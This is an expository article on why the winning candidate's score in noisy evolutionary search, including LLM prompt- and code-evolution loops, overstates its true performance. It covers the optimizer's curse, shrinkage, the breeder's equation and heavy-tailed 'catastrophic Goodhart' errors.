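# Optimising noisy estimates in evolutionary search: why selected solutions look better than they are

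## Evolutionary search and the gap between score and true performance

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods in which a program makes candidate solutions, tests each one, keeps those that did best and alters them to make the next batch. It needs only a way to test a design, not a formula for how performance depends on the design. A candidate can therefore be the diameters of a nozzle, the structure of a neural network, the source code of a program, or a paragraph of instructions for a language model.

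Three traditions of evolutionary search developed in the 1960s. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace evolutionary programming to San Diego, genetic algorithms to Ann Arbor, and evolution strategies to a group of students at the Technical University of Berlin. The Berlin work began with physical experiments rather than computer models. In June 1964 the students used a simple random procedure to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The procedure outperformed two numerical methods, one that changed a single variable at a time and one that followed an estimated slope. Turbulent air disturbs measurements, so evolution strategies have involved noisy scores since their first trial.

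### One generation, step by step

A hot-water nozzle that the Berlin group later optimised illustrates the process. Each candidate is described by a list of diameters, one for each of several points along the nozzle. A generation starts from a few such lists, the parents. The program creates offspring by copying a parent, or by mixing the numbers of two or more parents, and adding a small random amount to each diameter. An experimenter or a simulation tests every offspring and records how well it works as its score. Selection keeps the best-scoring candidates and discards the rest. The survivors become the parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

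Selection gives the search its direction. Random changes to a diameter have no preferred direction, and Beyer and Schwefel note that if every offspring became a parent, the population would wander at random. In this basic form of the method, the scores are the only source of information about quality, so an error in the scores misdirects the search.

### Three schemes

The oldest scheme changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. It then kept the new version unless it was worse than the old one, in which case it went back. The scheme is called the (1+1) evolution strategy because one parent competes with one offspring in each generation.

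Larger populations allow truncation selection, which resembles what plant and animal breeders do. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, define it as sorting N candidates by score and letting the top θ × N populate the next generation. With 100 candidates and θ = 0.1, ten survive. A smaller θ means stronger selection. Designers also have to decide what happens to the parents. Under "plus" selection, parents compete with their offspring, and a high-scoring parent can survive for many generations. Under "comma" selection, the program discards every parent after one generation, even one that scored higher than all its offspring.

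In the most recent scheme, a language model writes the variations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind. In each round, the language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the higher-scoring programs seed the next round. The model makes informed edits to working code rather than randomly changing characters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. The system gives a model a record of how the current prompt performed, with comments on what went wrong, and asks it for a better prompt.

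*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies a simplified version with a single current instruction, the incumbent. In each generation, a language model reads the incumbent, a description of the task and four cases the incumbent got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores all four on a set of test questions, and the best one replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. The scheme combines choosing the best of several candidates with the parent-against-offspring contest of the (1+1) strategy.

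### True performance, score and noise

A designer wants a candidate that does well in general, not merely on the day of the test. Its true performance is the average result it would achieve over all the cases it could meet. Agrawal and colleagues write their objective in just this form, as the expected value of a quality measure over a distribution of tasks. Nobody can run a candidate on every possible task, however, so their system returns the candidate with the best average on a finite validation set. The designer wants one quantity and the program selects on another. A short equation connects them:

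score = true performance + error

Jin and Branke (2005) began their survey, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, with this equation, and Halim, Singh and Ray (2026) still start from it in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*. Both papers assume that the error averages zero. This kind of error, which takes a new random value with each measurement, is called noise. It raises some scores and lowers others, and the mean of very many measurements of one candidate would approach that candidate's true performance.

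Biological evolution has the same gap between score and true performance. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Mallein, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each individual has an inherited value, its genotype, and an observable value, its phenotype, which equals the genotype plus a random fluctuation. The individuals with the highest phenotypes survive, partly through luck, but their offspring inherit only the genotype.

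The equation leaves open whether the average is the right target and whether the noise is equally large for every candidate. The average is the usual choice, but Goschin and colleagues point out that a median may suit some applications better, for example where a few extreme results would dominate the mean, and that in finance the right choice depends on one's attitude to risk. Halim and colleagues call the noise homoscedastic if it is equally large for every candidate and heteroscedastic if it is not. Their example of heteroscedastic noise is a simulation that becomes unstable for certain designs, so that the scores of those designs scatter more widely than the rest. They also remark that most studies of noisy optimisation have tested only the homoscedastic case, which is simpler and probably less realistic.

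### An instruction scored on 64 questions

One of Hu and Tang's tasks illustrates the equation. A small language model sorts questions by the type of answer they seek, choosing among 50 labels. For instance, a question about when something happened should get the label for dates. Each candidate is an instruction to the model, and the search tries to improve on the starting instruction, "Classify the question." A candidate's true performance is the share of all such questions that the model would label correctly when following it, and its score is the share of 64 questions that the model labels correctly.

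Suppose that two rewrites, A and B, are equally good, each leading to the right label on 70% of all questions. Either would get about 45 right on average in a random sample of 64, but a given sample may contain more or fewer of the questions it gets right. The standard deviation of a share p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 64 this is 5.7 percentage points, and the score will miss the true 70% by more than that about a third of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar case in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The gap is little evidence of a real difference, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5.

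Testing A and B on the same 64 questions makes the comparison less noisy, because an easy batch raises both scores. Only the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 20% of all questions, which is near the top of the range that Hu and Tang observed between rewrites and incumbents, there will be about 13 among the 64. Because A and B are equally good, each of the 13 is as likely to favour A as B. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points, compared with 8.1 if they were tested on separate sets of questions. The scores tie exactly only about one time in nine. The rest of the time, one of two equally good instructions looks better than the other, and a loop that keeps the higher score is choosing between them by chance.

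Errors of this size occur in practice. Hu and Tang scored their starting instructions and those the loops had evolved on 64 questions they had not used for selection. The estimates of the gain were typically off by 5.7 points, about as much as the loops typically gained.

The arithmetic above assumes that every measurement uses newly drawn questions. Most systems reuse one set for many generations, so scoring an instruction again leaves the error from the choice of questions unchanged.

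### Where the noise comes from

A small test sample is one of several sources of noise. Jin and Branke name sensor error and randomised simulation as other common ones. A drag measurement in a wind tunnel fluctuates with the air, and a simulation that draws random numbers gives a different result on each run. They also describe searches over neural network structures, where the program scores each structure by training a network from random weights. The same structure can therefore produce a good network on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

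Language models add another source of noise, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, the error that comes from which questions were sampled. Across many comparisons between pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was typically larger. This affects the cost of evaluation, because averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Nearly all the noise in Hu and Tang's classifier is data noise, because they had the model give its most probable answer every time.

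Some searches have little or no noise. Georgiev and colleagues used deterministic programs to evaluate solutions to mathematical problems. If the task is to find a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles, the program counts the edges and checks for triangles. The count is exact and repeatable, so the best graph found is as good as its score.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to a goal once people or programs optimise the measure itself. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law takes its name from a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

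Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The one that applies to noisy scores is regressional, in which the proxy equals the goal plus a random error that averages zero. Anyone who picks candidates with a high proxy value picks partly for a high goal value and partly for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic form of the law and an unavoidable one, since any inexact measure produces it. It requires no flaw in the evaluator and nobody gaming the test, whereas in the other three mechanisms the proxy diverges from the goal for some systematic reason.

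### Two separate questions

Whether the winner's score is too high is a separate question from whether noise makes the search find worse solutions. Suppose the loop keeps instruction A because it scored 76% and B scored 70%, though the true performance of both is 70%. A's logged score is six points too high, but the user has lost nothing because B was no better. If B's true performance had been 73%, choosing A on the same scores would also have left the user with an instruction three points worse.

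A search can perform better even when its scores are less accurate. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* analyses the (1+1) strategy on an idealised quadratic function. If the program never measures the parent again, it overvalues the parent and replaces it less often, yet the search performs better than it would with re-evaluation. Jin and Branke also cite a few studies in which moderate noise improved the search by letting the program leave a solution that beat all its neighbours but was not the best overall.

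Researchers can check whether a candidate's score is too high by comparing it with the candidate's result on a held-out set, meaning test items that the search never used. To find out whether noise harmed the search, they must instead compare whole runs with more and with less noise, and judge the runs by the true performance of the solutions they deliver.

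## Why the winner's score is too high, and by how much

Instructions A and B from the earlier example both have a true performance of 70% and are scored on the same 64 questions. Over repeated draws of the questions, each score averages 70%, but the higher of the two averages more because it lies above their midpoint by half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so its average size is about 4.5 points. A loop that logs the better score will therefore record about 72.2% on average, whichever instruction it picks.

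This overstatement of 2.2 points is a small example of the optimizer's curse, which also arises when the candidates differ in quality.

### The premises and the proof

The argument has three premises:

- Each score is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero.
- The program picks the candidate with the highest score.
- The errors are sometimes large enough to change the ranking, so that the truly best candidate does not always come out on top.

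Call the winner w and the truly best candidate b. If several candidates tie for best, b is any one of them, fixed before the scoring. Then, on average over the noise:

score of w ≥ score of b = true performance of b ≥ true performance of w

The first step holds because the winner has the highest score, so it never scores below b. The middle step is an equality because the scores played no part in choosing b, so the errors in b's score average zero. The last step holds because no candidate is truly better than b. The chain starts with the winner's average score and ends with its average true performance, so the average overstatement cannot be negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives essentially this proof. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) does too, and adds that the overstatement averages zero only if the program is certain to pick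 the best candidate.

The proof allows the errors to have any distribution, to be correlated, and to be larger for some candidates than for others. The first premise is also stronger than necessary, since the proof uses it only for b.

Following the chain step by step also splits the average overstatement into two parts:

overstatement = (score of w − score of b) + (true performance of b − true performance of w)

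The second part is the performance that the designer loses by not getting the best candidate. Neither part can be negative, so the average overstatement is at least as large as this loss. It can also be much larger, as with A and B, where the loss is zero and all 2.2 points come from the first part.

*The Effect of Selection Errors in Cost Estimation* (1970) drew the same distinction for engineers choosing among alternative plans, measuring the gap between an alternative's estimated and actual outcome separately from the regret of not having selected the best one. The gap was largest when the alternatives were nearly equal and shrank as the differences between them grew. The article concluded that selection could not explain many of the deviations that estimators observe in practice. In evolutionary search too, a disappointing result may have causes other than selection.

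### Where the idea comes from

James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. By an option's true value they meant what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when finding the true value would cost millions. Similarly, a designer who scores an instruction on 64 questions has only an estimate of its true value. Smith and Winkler took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected, from Harrison and March (1984). Under the optimizer's curse, this difference is negative on average.

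The older name, "winner's curse", comes from auctions. Several firms bid for the same tract, each relying on its own expert's estimate of the value, and the firm with the most optimistic expert tends to win. Thaler (1988) distinguished two versions of the curse. In one, the winning bid exceeds the tract's value and the firm loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the expert estimated, which can happen even if the firm makes a profit. Overstatement in evolutionary search corresponds to the milder version. The statistics are much the same, although a search has one program scoring many solutions instead of many bidders valuing one object.

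Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Andrew Gelman reached a similar result independently in 2007, as Gelman recounts in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). They studied a decision maker who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs of those choices to value the whole plan. The average is too high because each choice tends to favour an option whose payoff is overestimated. Averaging over many choices reduces the scatter of the estimate but not the bias. A designer who averages the winning scores from fifty searches has the same problem.

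### Smith and Winkler's figures

Smith and Winkler began with options that all have the same true value and gave each estimate an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. This excess scales with the standard deviation of the noise, so if the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good candidates will look about 6 points better than it is, on average.

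The figures grow with the number of candidates because more draws give more chances of a large error. If a single draw has probability F of falling below some level, then K independent draws all fall below it with probability F^K. For ten draws to have an even chance of all falling below a level, each must have a 93% chance, which puts the level 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The growth is slow, however, and it takes about thirty candidates to double the figure for four.

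Equal options are the worst case in one respect, because nothing real separates them. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise standard deviation of one. Their published overstatements were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them with much larger ones:

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Overstatement as published in 2006 | Corrected overstatement |
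|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatement falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the original article suggested. When the options are one noise standard deviation apart, the program picks the best one nearly three times in four, but the winner's estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

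Smith and Winkler put the mistake down to an error in their simulation model but did not describe the error. The 2006 column appears to contain only the first part of the sum given earlier, without the loss from choosing the wrong option. For Δ = 1, the winner's estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the true value of the best option. But the winner is sometimes one of the other two options, so its own true value averages only about 0.68, and the correct overstatement is 0.54. Anyone who checks a search by comparing the winner's score with the best true performance available, instead of the winner's own true performance, will make the same mistake.

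### When candidates share part of their error

All these figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler illustrated the effect of correlation with two options that have the same true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors always have opposite signs, the average overstatement is as large as possible, because one estimate is always too high.

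In evolutionary search, testing instructions on the same questions makes their scores positively correlated, which reduces the average overstatement of the winner's score. For A and B, the overstatement would average about 3.2 points if each instruction had its own 64 questions, but with shared questions it averages 2.2.

A loop that measures gains over an incumbent adds another shared error. If the incumbent scores 3 points too low, every rewrite appears to gain 3 points more than it does. Hu and Tang therefore divide the noise in a measured gain into a part common to all the candidates in a generation and a part specific to each. The common part cannot affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero if the loop draws new questions each time. Only the specific part contributes to the optimizer's curse, and in their runs it made up roughly half the noise variance.

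### The normal model

Smith and Winkler fixed the true values in advance, but an evolutionary program generates its candidates at random, so we can reasonably treat their true performances as random. Suppose these follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true spread, and scoring adds independent normal noise with standard deviation e. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

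The program scores K candidates and picks the highest. On average, the winner's score exceeds the mean of all such candidates by

measured advantage = k_K × √(s² + e²)

where k_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The values of k_K are the ones that Smith and Winkler computed for equal options: 0.56 for K = 2, 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.54 for K = 10. For K = 16 it is 1.77. Textbooks often approximate k_K by √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang point out that this works only for large K. For K = 4 it gives 1.67, far above the correct 1.03.

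How much of the measured advantage is real depends on the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Reliability is also the correlation between two independent rounds of scoring the same candidates. It is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if all the candidates are equally good.

A candidate that scores above the mean has usually had some help from luck, and in the normal model the average division between quality and luck follows the two variances:

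expected true performance = mean + h² × (score − mean)

Statisticians call this calculation shrinkage, because it moves each score towards the mean. The formula holds for the winner as well as for a random candidate. Whether a candidate wins depends on the other candidates' scores, but if the errors are independent, those scores add no information about the candidate's error once its own score is known. So on average a share h² of the winner's measured advantage is real, and the remaining 1 − h² is overstatement.

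Suppose that s is 3 points and e is 4 points. A score on about 130 questions has noise of this size if the model answers 70% of them correctly. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points, and their reliability is 9/25, or 0.36. The table gives the resulting averages in points, each rounded separately:

| Candidates K | Measured advantage | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
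| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

With four candidates, the winner scores 5.1 points above the average candidate, but only 1.9 points of that lead are real. Going from four candidates to sixteen adds 1.3 points of real performance and 2.4 points of overstatement. Noise accounts for 64% of the lead, even though its standard deviation is only a third larger than that of true performance, because the lead divides in proportion to the variances, 16 to 9.

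More precise measurement helps a search pick a better candidate, even though the winning score is lower. Halving the noise to 2 points takes about four times as many questions. With four candidates, the measured advantage then falls from 5.1 points to 3.7, while the real advantage rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Comparing two search methods by their winning scores can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

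If half of the noise variance is common to all candidates, the same formulas apply, but with a noise variance of 8 (the half specific to each candidate) instead of 16. The winner's overstatement relative to the average candidate drops from 3.3 points to 2.0, and its real advantage rises to about 2.2.

The model is least accurate when true performances are far from normally distributed. For instance, Hu and Tang found that it overestimates reliability when a few rewrites fail catastrophically. Such failures increase the spread of true performances but provide little information about how the top candidates differ.

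### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders knew this relationship long before anyone applied it to optimisation. A breeder who keeps the highest-yielding cows wants to know how much of their advantage will appear in the next generation. The breeder's equation gives the answer:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the selected animals exceed the herd average. R is the response, the amount by which their offspring exceed it. In breeding, h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in yield that parents pass on. If the selected cows give 1,000 litres a year more than average and the heritability is 0.36, their offspring should give about 360 litres more than average. The other 640 litres came from good pasture, good health and other advantages that the offspring do not inherit.

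Hu and Tang show that the normal model yields the same equation when the candidates' errors are independent. The winner's measured advantage, k_K × √(s² + e²), replaces S, and its real advantage replaces R. Reliability replaces heritability because a copy of a program inherits all of the original's true performance.

The equation also applies to searches that keep several candidates, with S as the survivors' average measured advantage. In a large population with normally distributed scores, the top tenth of scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With s = 3 and e = 4, the survivors' scores average 8.8 points above the population mean and their true performance averages 3.2 points above it, nearly the same as for the single best of sixteen.

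### Accepting a candidate adds to the bias

The model so far describes the highest-scoring candidate, whether or not the program adopts it. Many loops adopt that candidate only if it also beats the incumbent, and this test adds its own bias, even when there is only one candidate.

Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the incumbent by exactly one standard deviation of the noise in their measured difference. The loop accepts it if the error in its favour is larger than that, which happens about 16% of the time. The error averages zero over all such trials but 1.53 standard deviations over the accepted ones, because the loop rejects every trial with a smaller or negative error. (In symbols, the average is e × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)), where e is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below a given value.) If e is 4 points, the rewrite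 is truly 4 points worse, but when the loop accepts it, the logged gain averages about 2.1 points.

The bias depends strongly on the candidate's true quality. An accepted rewrite that is exactly as good as the incumbent has an average error of 0.80 standard deviations, while one that is a standard deviation better has an average error of only 0.29. A rewrite that is two standard deviations worse is accepted about 2% of the time, with an average error of 2.37 when it is. Worse candidates need larger errors in their favour to be accepted, so the bias is largest in searches where most changes make the candidate worse.

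In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) treats this effect as the most general of the three curses. It requires only that a decision maker accept an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold, even if there are no rival bidders or other options to compare. Companies that test changes to their websites face the same problem when they use one experiment both to choose a change and to estimate its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) report that the bias grows with the sampling noise and the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

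Testing several candidates increases the risk that a harmful one passes. If a loop tries four rewrites, each truly worse than the incumbent by one noise standard deviation and each with independent noise, the chance that at least one scores higher than the incumbent is about 50%, compared with 16% for a single rewrite.

### Scores that already allow for luck

One objection is that a sensible decision maker would never suffer from the winner's curse, because they would know that high scores are partly luck and could correct every score before comparing them. Thaler similarly points out that the curse cannot occur in an auction if all the bidders are rational.

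The objection is correct, provided that the scores are posterior means. A posterior mean is a candidate's expected true performance, given the data and prior knowledge of what candidates are usually like. In the normal model, the shrinkage formula gives exactly this number. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average. The choice depends only on the data, so the chosen candidate's posterior mean is still its expected true performance.

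This is consistent with the earlier proof because posterior means violate its first premise, that scores are unbiased. An unbiased score matches a candidate's true performance when averaged over repeated evaluations of that candidate. A posterior mean matches the average true performance of the candidates that get the same result, and a noisy score cannot have both properties. With s = 3 and e = 4, true performances have a standard deviation of 3 points. Unbiased scores have a larger one, 5 points, because they include the noise, while posterior means have a smaller one, 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 points. An exceptionally good candidate's posterior mean is therefore too low on average. The designer accepts this error because the estimate remains correct on average after selection.

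The correction also depends on knowing the mean and spread of the candidates' true performances. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get these distributions, and wrong values can bring back part of the bias. Suppose a designer believes the spread of true performances is 6 points when it is 3. The designer will use a reliability of 0.69 instead of 0.36 and credit the best of four candidates with an advantage of 3.6 points. The real advantage is 1.9, so about half of the original overstatement of 3.3 points remains. If the designer underestimates the spread, the winner turns out better than predicted.

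*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* resolves an apparent contradiction. With a very wide prior, shrinkage has almost no effect, so choosing by posterior mean is nearly the same as choosing by raw score, yet the first method is supposed to be unbiased and the second biased. The guarantee of unbiasedness holds only if the true performances are as widely spread as the prior assumes. In that case the candidates differ so much that noise would rarely change their ranking, and raw scores would do little harm. People who use a very wide prior to express ignorance usually face candidates that are closer together, so their correction removes only part of the curse.

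Smith and Winkler's remedy was to estimate part of the prior from the options, by shrinking each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. Evolutionary search suits this method because every generation supplies a new group of scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise is known to have a standard deviation of 4, the standard deviation of the true scores must be about √(25 − 16) = 3. With only a few candidates, that estimate is very noisy.

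### Whether the top score is still the best choice

Gelman points out that the winner's curse makes the estimate too optimistic but need not make the decision a bad one. This is true in the normal model, where all the candidates have the same prior mean and the same reliability. Shrinkage then applies the same formula to every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean. No other rule based on these scores would choose better on average.

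The conclusion requires equal noise and a common prior. If some scores are noisier than others, the noisier ones should shrink further, and a candidate with a lower but more accurate score can move to the top. The ranking can also change if candidates have different priors because they come from different sources, such as small edits to a proven program and complete rewrites. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that, with a correct prior, choosing by posterior mean is never worse on average than choosing by raw score, and is better whenever the candidate with the highest raw score doesn't have the highest posterior mean.

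Even with equal noise, the objection applies only to the choice among the new candidates. A program must also decide whether the best of them should replace the incumbent, which depends on the size of its advantage as well as its rank. Suppose that the average rewrite is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent, with s = 3, and that the noise in the measured gain is 4 points and independent for each rewrite. A rewrite with a measured gain of 2 points is 6 points above the average rewrite. Only 0.36 × 6, or about 2.2 points, of that difference is likely to be real, so the rewrite's expected true effect is −4 + 2.2, a loss of 1.8 points. Even if it is the best of its generation, adopting it would make the program worse on average.

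Rasmusen (1992) used the same reasoning to explain why managers turn down projects that look profitable, which outsiders see as excessive caution. A project with an unusually high estimate has probably benefited from error. The project that a rational manager only just refuses seems clearly profitable but would earn nothing.

Hu and Tang derive the measured gain above which adopting a rewrite improves a loop's expected true score. This threshold is −μ × e²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite. In the example, it is 4 × 16/9, or about 7.1 points. The rule accounts for only the current generation and requires values for μ, s and e. Many loops accept every positive measured gain, which is the best rule under these assumptions only if the average rewrite is exactly as good as the incumbent.

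## When selecting harder reduces the real gain

In the normal model, scoring more candidates always raises the winner's expected true performance, though by less each time. In the earlier example, with a true spread of 3 points and noise of 4, the winner's real advantage was 2.8 points with 10 candidates and 4.5 with 100. It would be 5.8 with 1,000 and 6.9 with 10,000, so the designer may decide that another tenfold increase isn't worth the money.

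An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the current winner, and the swap does harm on average only if candidates with higher scores tend to be truly worse. In the normal model they never do, because expected true performance rises linearly with the score. They also never do when the errors are independent and have a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, such as a uniform or two-sided exponential (Laplace) density. Harder selection in a single round can therefore do harm only if the errors have some other shape or depend on the candidate.

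### A rare fault

Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution and that the evaluator is exact 99% of the time. In the other 1% of measurements a fault adds 20 to the score, as when a simulation breaks down and returns an absurdly good result. (The fault raises every candidate's average score by 0.2, which has no effect on their ranking.) The program picks the highest score among K candidates:

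| Candidates K | Chance of at least one fault | Winner's expected true value | Same, with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.54 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.50 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.51 | 3.85 |

The winner of 100 candidates has a lower true value, on average, than the winner of 10. Ten candidates usually include no faulty ones, so the program finds the best of them, but a hundred usually include at least one, and a faulty candidate beats all the sound ones whatever its true value. When that happens, the winner's true value averages only 0.28, because it is the best of just the one or two faulty candidates. The average winning score still rises from 3.3 to 13.8, so a designer who watches only the scores would conclude that the larger search had gone much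 better.

Selecting harder does harm here because the expected true value falls as the score rises from 3 to 20. A score of 3 almost certainly belongs to a candidate with a true value of 3, while a score of 20 belongs to a faulty candidate, whose expected true value is 0.

Above 20, a higher score again indicates a higher true value, which is why the search recovers for large K. The fault always adds the same amount, so when several candidates have it, their true values decide which one wins. About ten of every 1,000 candidates are faulty, so the winner among 1,000 is roughly the best of ten, and the winner among 10,000 is roughly the best of a hundred. When K is large, the fault wastes 99% of the evaluations, but selection among the remaining 1% still favours higher true values.

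Measuring reliability would not reveal this problem, because two independent rounds of scoring would have a correlation of 0.20, the same as if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of about 2. With normal errors of that size, the best of 10 would have an expected true value of 0.69 and the best of 100 would have 1.13. The breeder's equation assumes that expected true value rises in a straight line with the score, so it underestimates the true value from the small search by half and does not predict the decline.

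### Heavy-tailed errors

Real errors need not have a fixed size. In *On the Effects of Outliers on Evolutionary Optimization*, Arnold and Beyer observe that most studies of noise in evolutionary search assume normal errors, although outliers are common in practice and the noise sometimes lacks finite variance. They modelled such noise with the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. If larger samples keep producing larger errors, the recovery in the example may never happen.

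The relevant property is the tail of the distribution, the chance of a value above x as x becomes large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance eventually exceeds any exponentially falling curve, however slowly that curve falls. Lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed. A normal value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being more than 5 above it. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

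The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a candidate's score as the sum of its true value and an independent error, and selection as keeping only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. A candidate can pass a high threshold because it has a high true value, a large error, or some of each. Which is most likely depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error.

Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of a solution's true quality and the error in its estimate. If both are standard normal, the density of each falls as exp(−x²/2), so an even split of 5 and 5 has a relative density of exp(−25), while a split of 10 and 0 has exp(−50). The even split is about 70 billion times likelier, so a very high score implies a good deal of both quality and error. If the densities fall as exp(−√x) instead, the even split has exp(−4.5) and the lopsided one has exp(−3.2), which makes the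 lopsided one nearly four times likelier. At a score of 100 it is about sixty times likelier. A very high score then comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and nearly always from error if the error has the heavier tail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal version. Its theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. The error's tail must also be sufficiently heavier than the true value's, meaning that the chance of an error above t, divided by the chance of a true value above t, grows faster than t^p for some p greater than 1. Normal true values with power-law errors easily meet this condition. Raising the selection threshold a little then increases the expected true value of the candidates that pass it, but as the threshold keeps rising,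 that expected value falls back to the average of all candidates.

The proof divides the ways of passing a threshold t into three cases by the size of the true value. A true value near t is so much rarer than an error near t that the first case doesn't matter. A moderately large true value combined with a moderately large error is also too rare to matter, for the reason in the example above. Almost all candidates that pass therefore have an ordinary true value and an error near t. A heavy-tailed error is almost as likely to exceed t as t − 1 when t is large, so a candidate with a slightly higher true value is barely more likely to pass.

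A second theorem covers errors with light tails, such as normal errors. If the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, falls towards zero as t grows, then the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. The true values need only have a finite mean and no upper limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that the selected candidates are no better on average than random ones. They cannot be worse on average as long as the errors are independent of the true values, because a candidate with a higher true value needs less luck to pass the threshold and so is at least as likely to pass as any worse candidate. In evolutionary search, however, a random candidate may be a poor result. If most changes to a working program make it worse, a search that returns an average change produces a program worse than its parent.

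### Whether real scores meet the conditions

The evidence on tails comes mainly from reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers as a human judge would. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the problem. They take light-tailed scores as strong evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, but acknowledge that samples of this size can easily miss the extreme tail.

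In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. They then trained a language model on the transformed scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. The training score generally kept rising, but the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

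That experiment is less informative about searches that only rank their candidates. Raising scores to a power in this way leaves their order unchanged, so a program that keeps the highest scorer would make the same choices as before. The training method used by Zhang and colleagues responds to the size of each score, so a few huge scores can dominate the updates. An evolutionary method that weights candidates by their scores could have the same problem. The result of truncation selection depends on how the error in a score compares with the true value, and no transformation of the finished score can change that.

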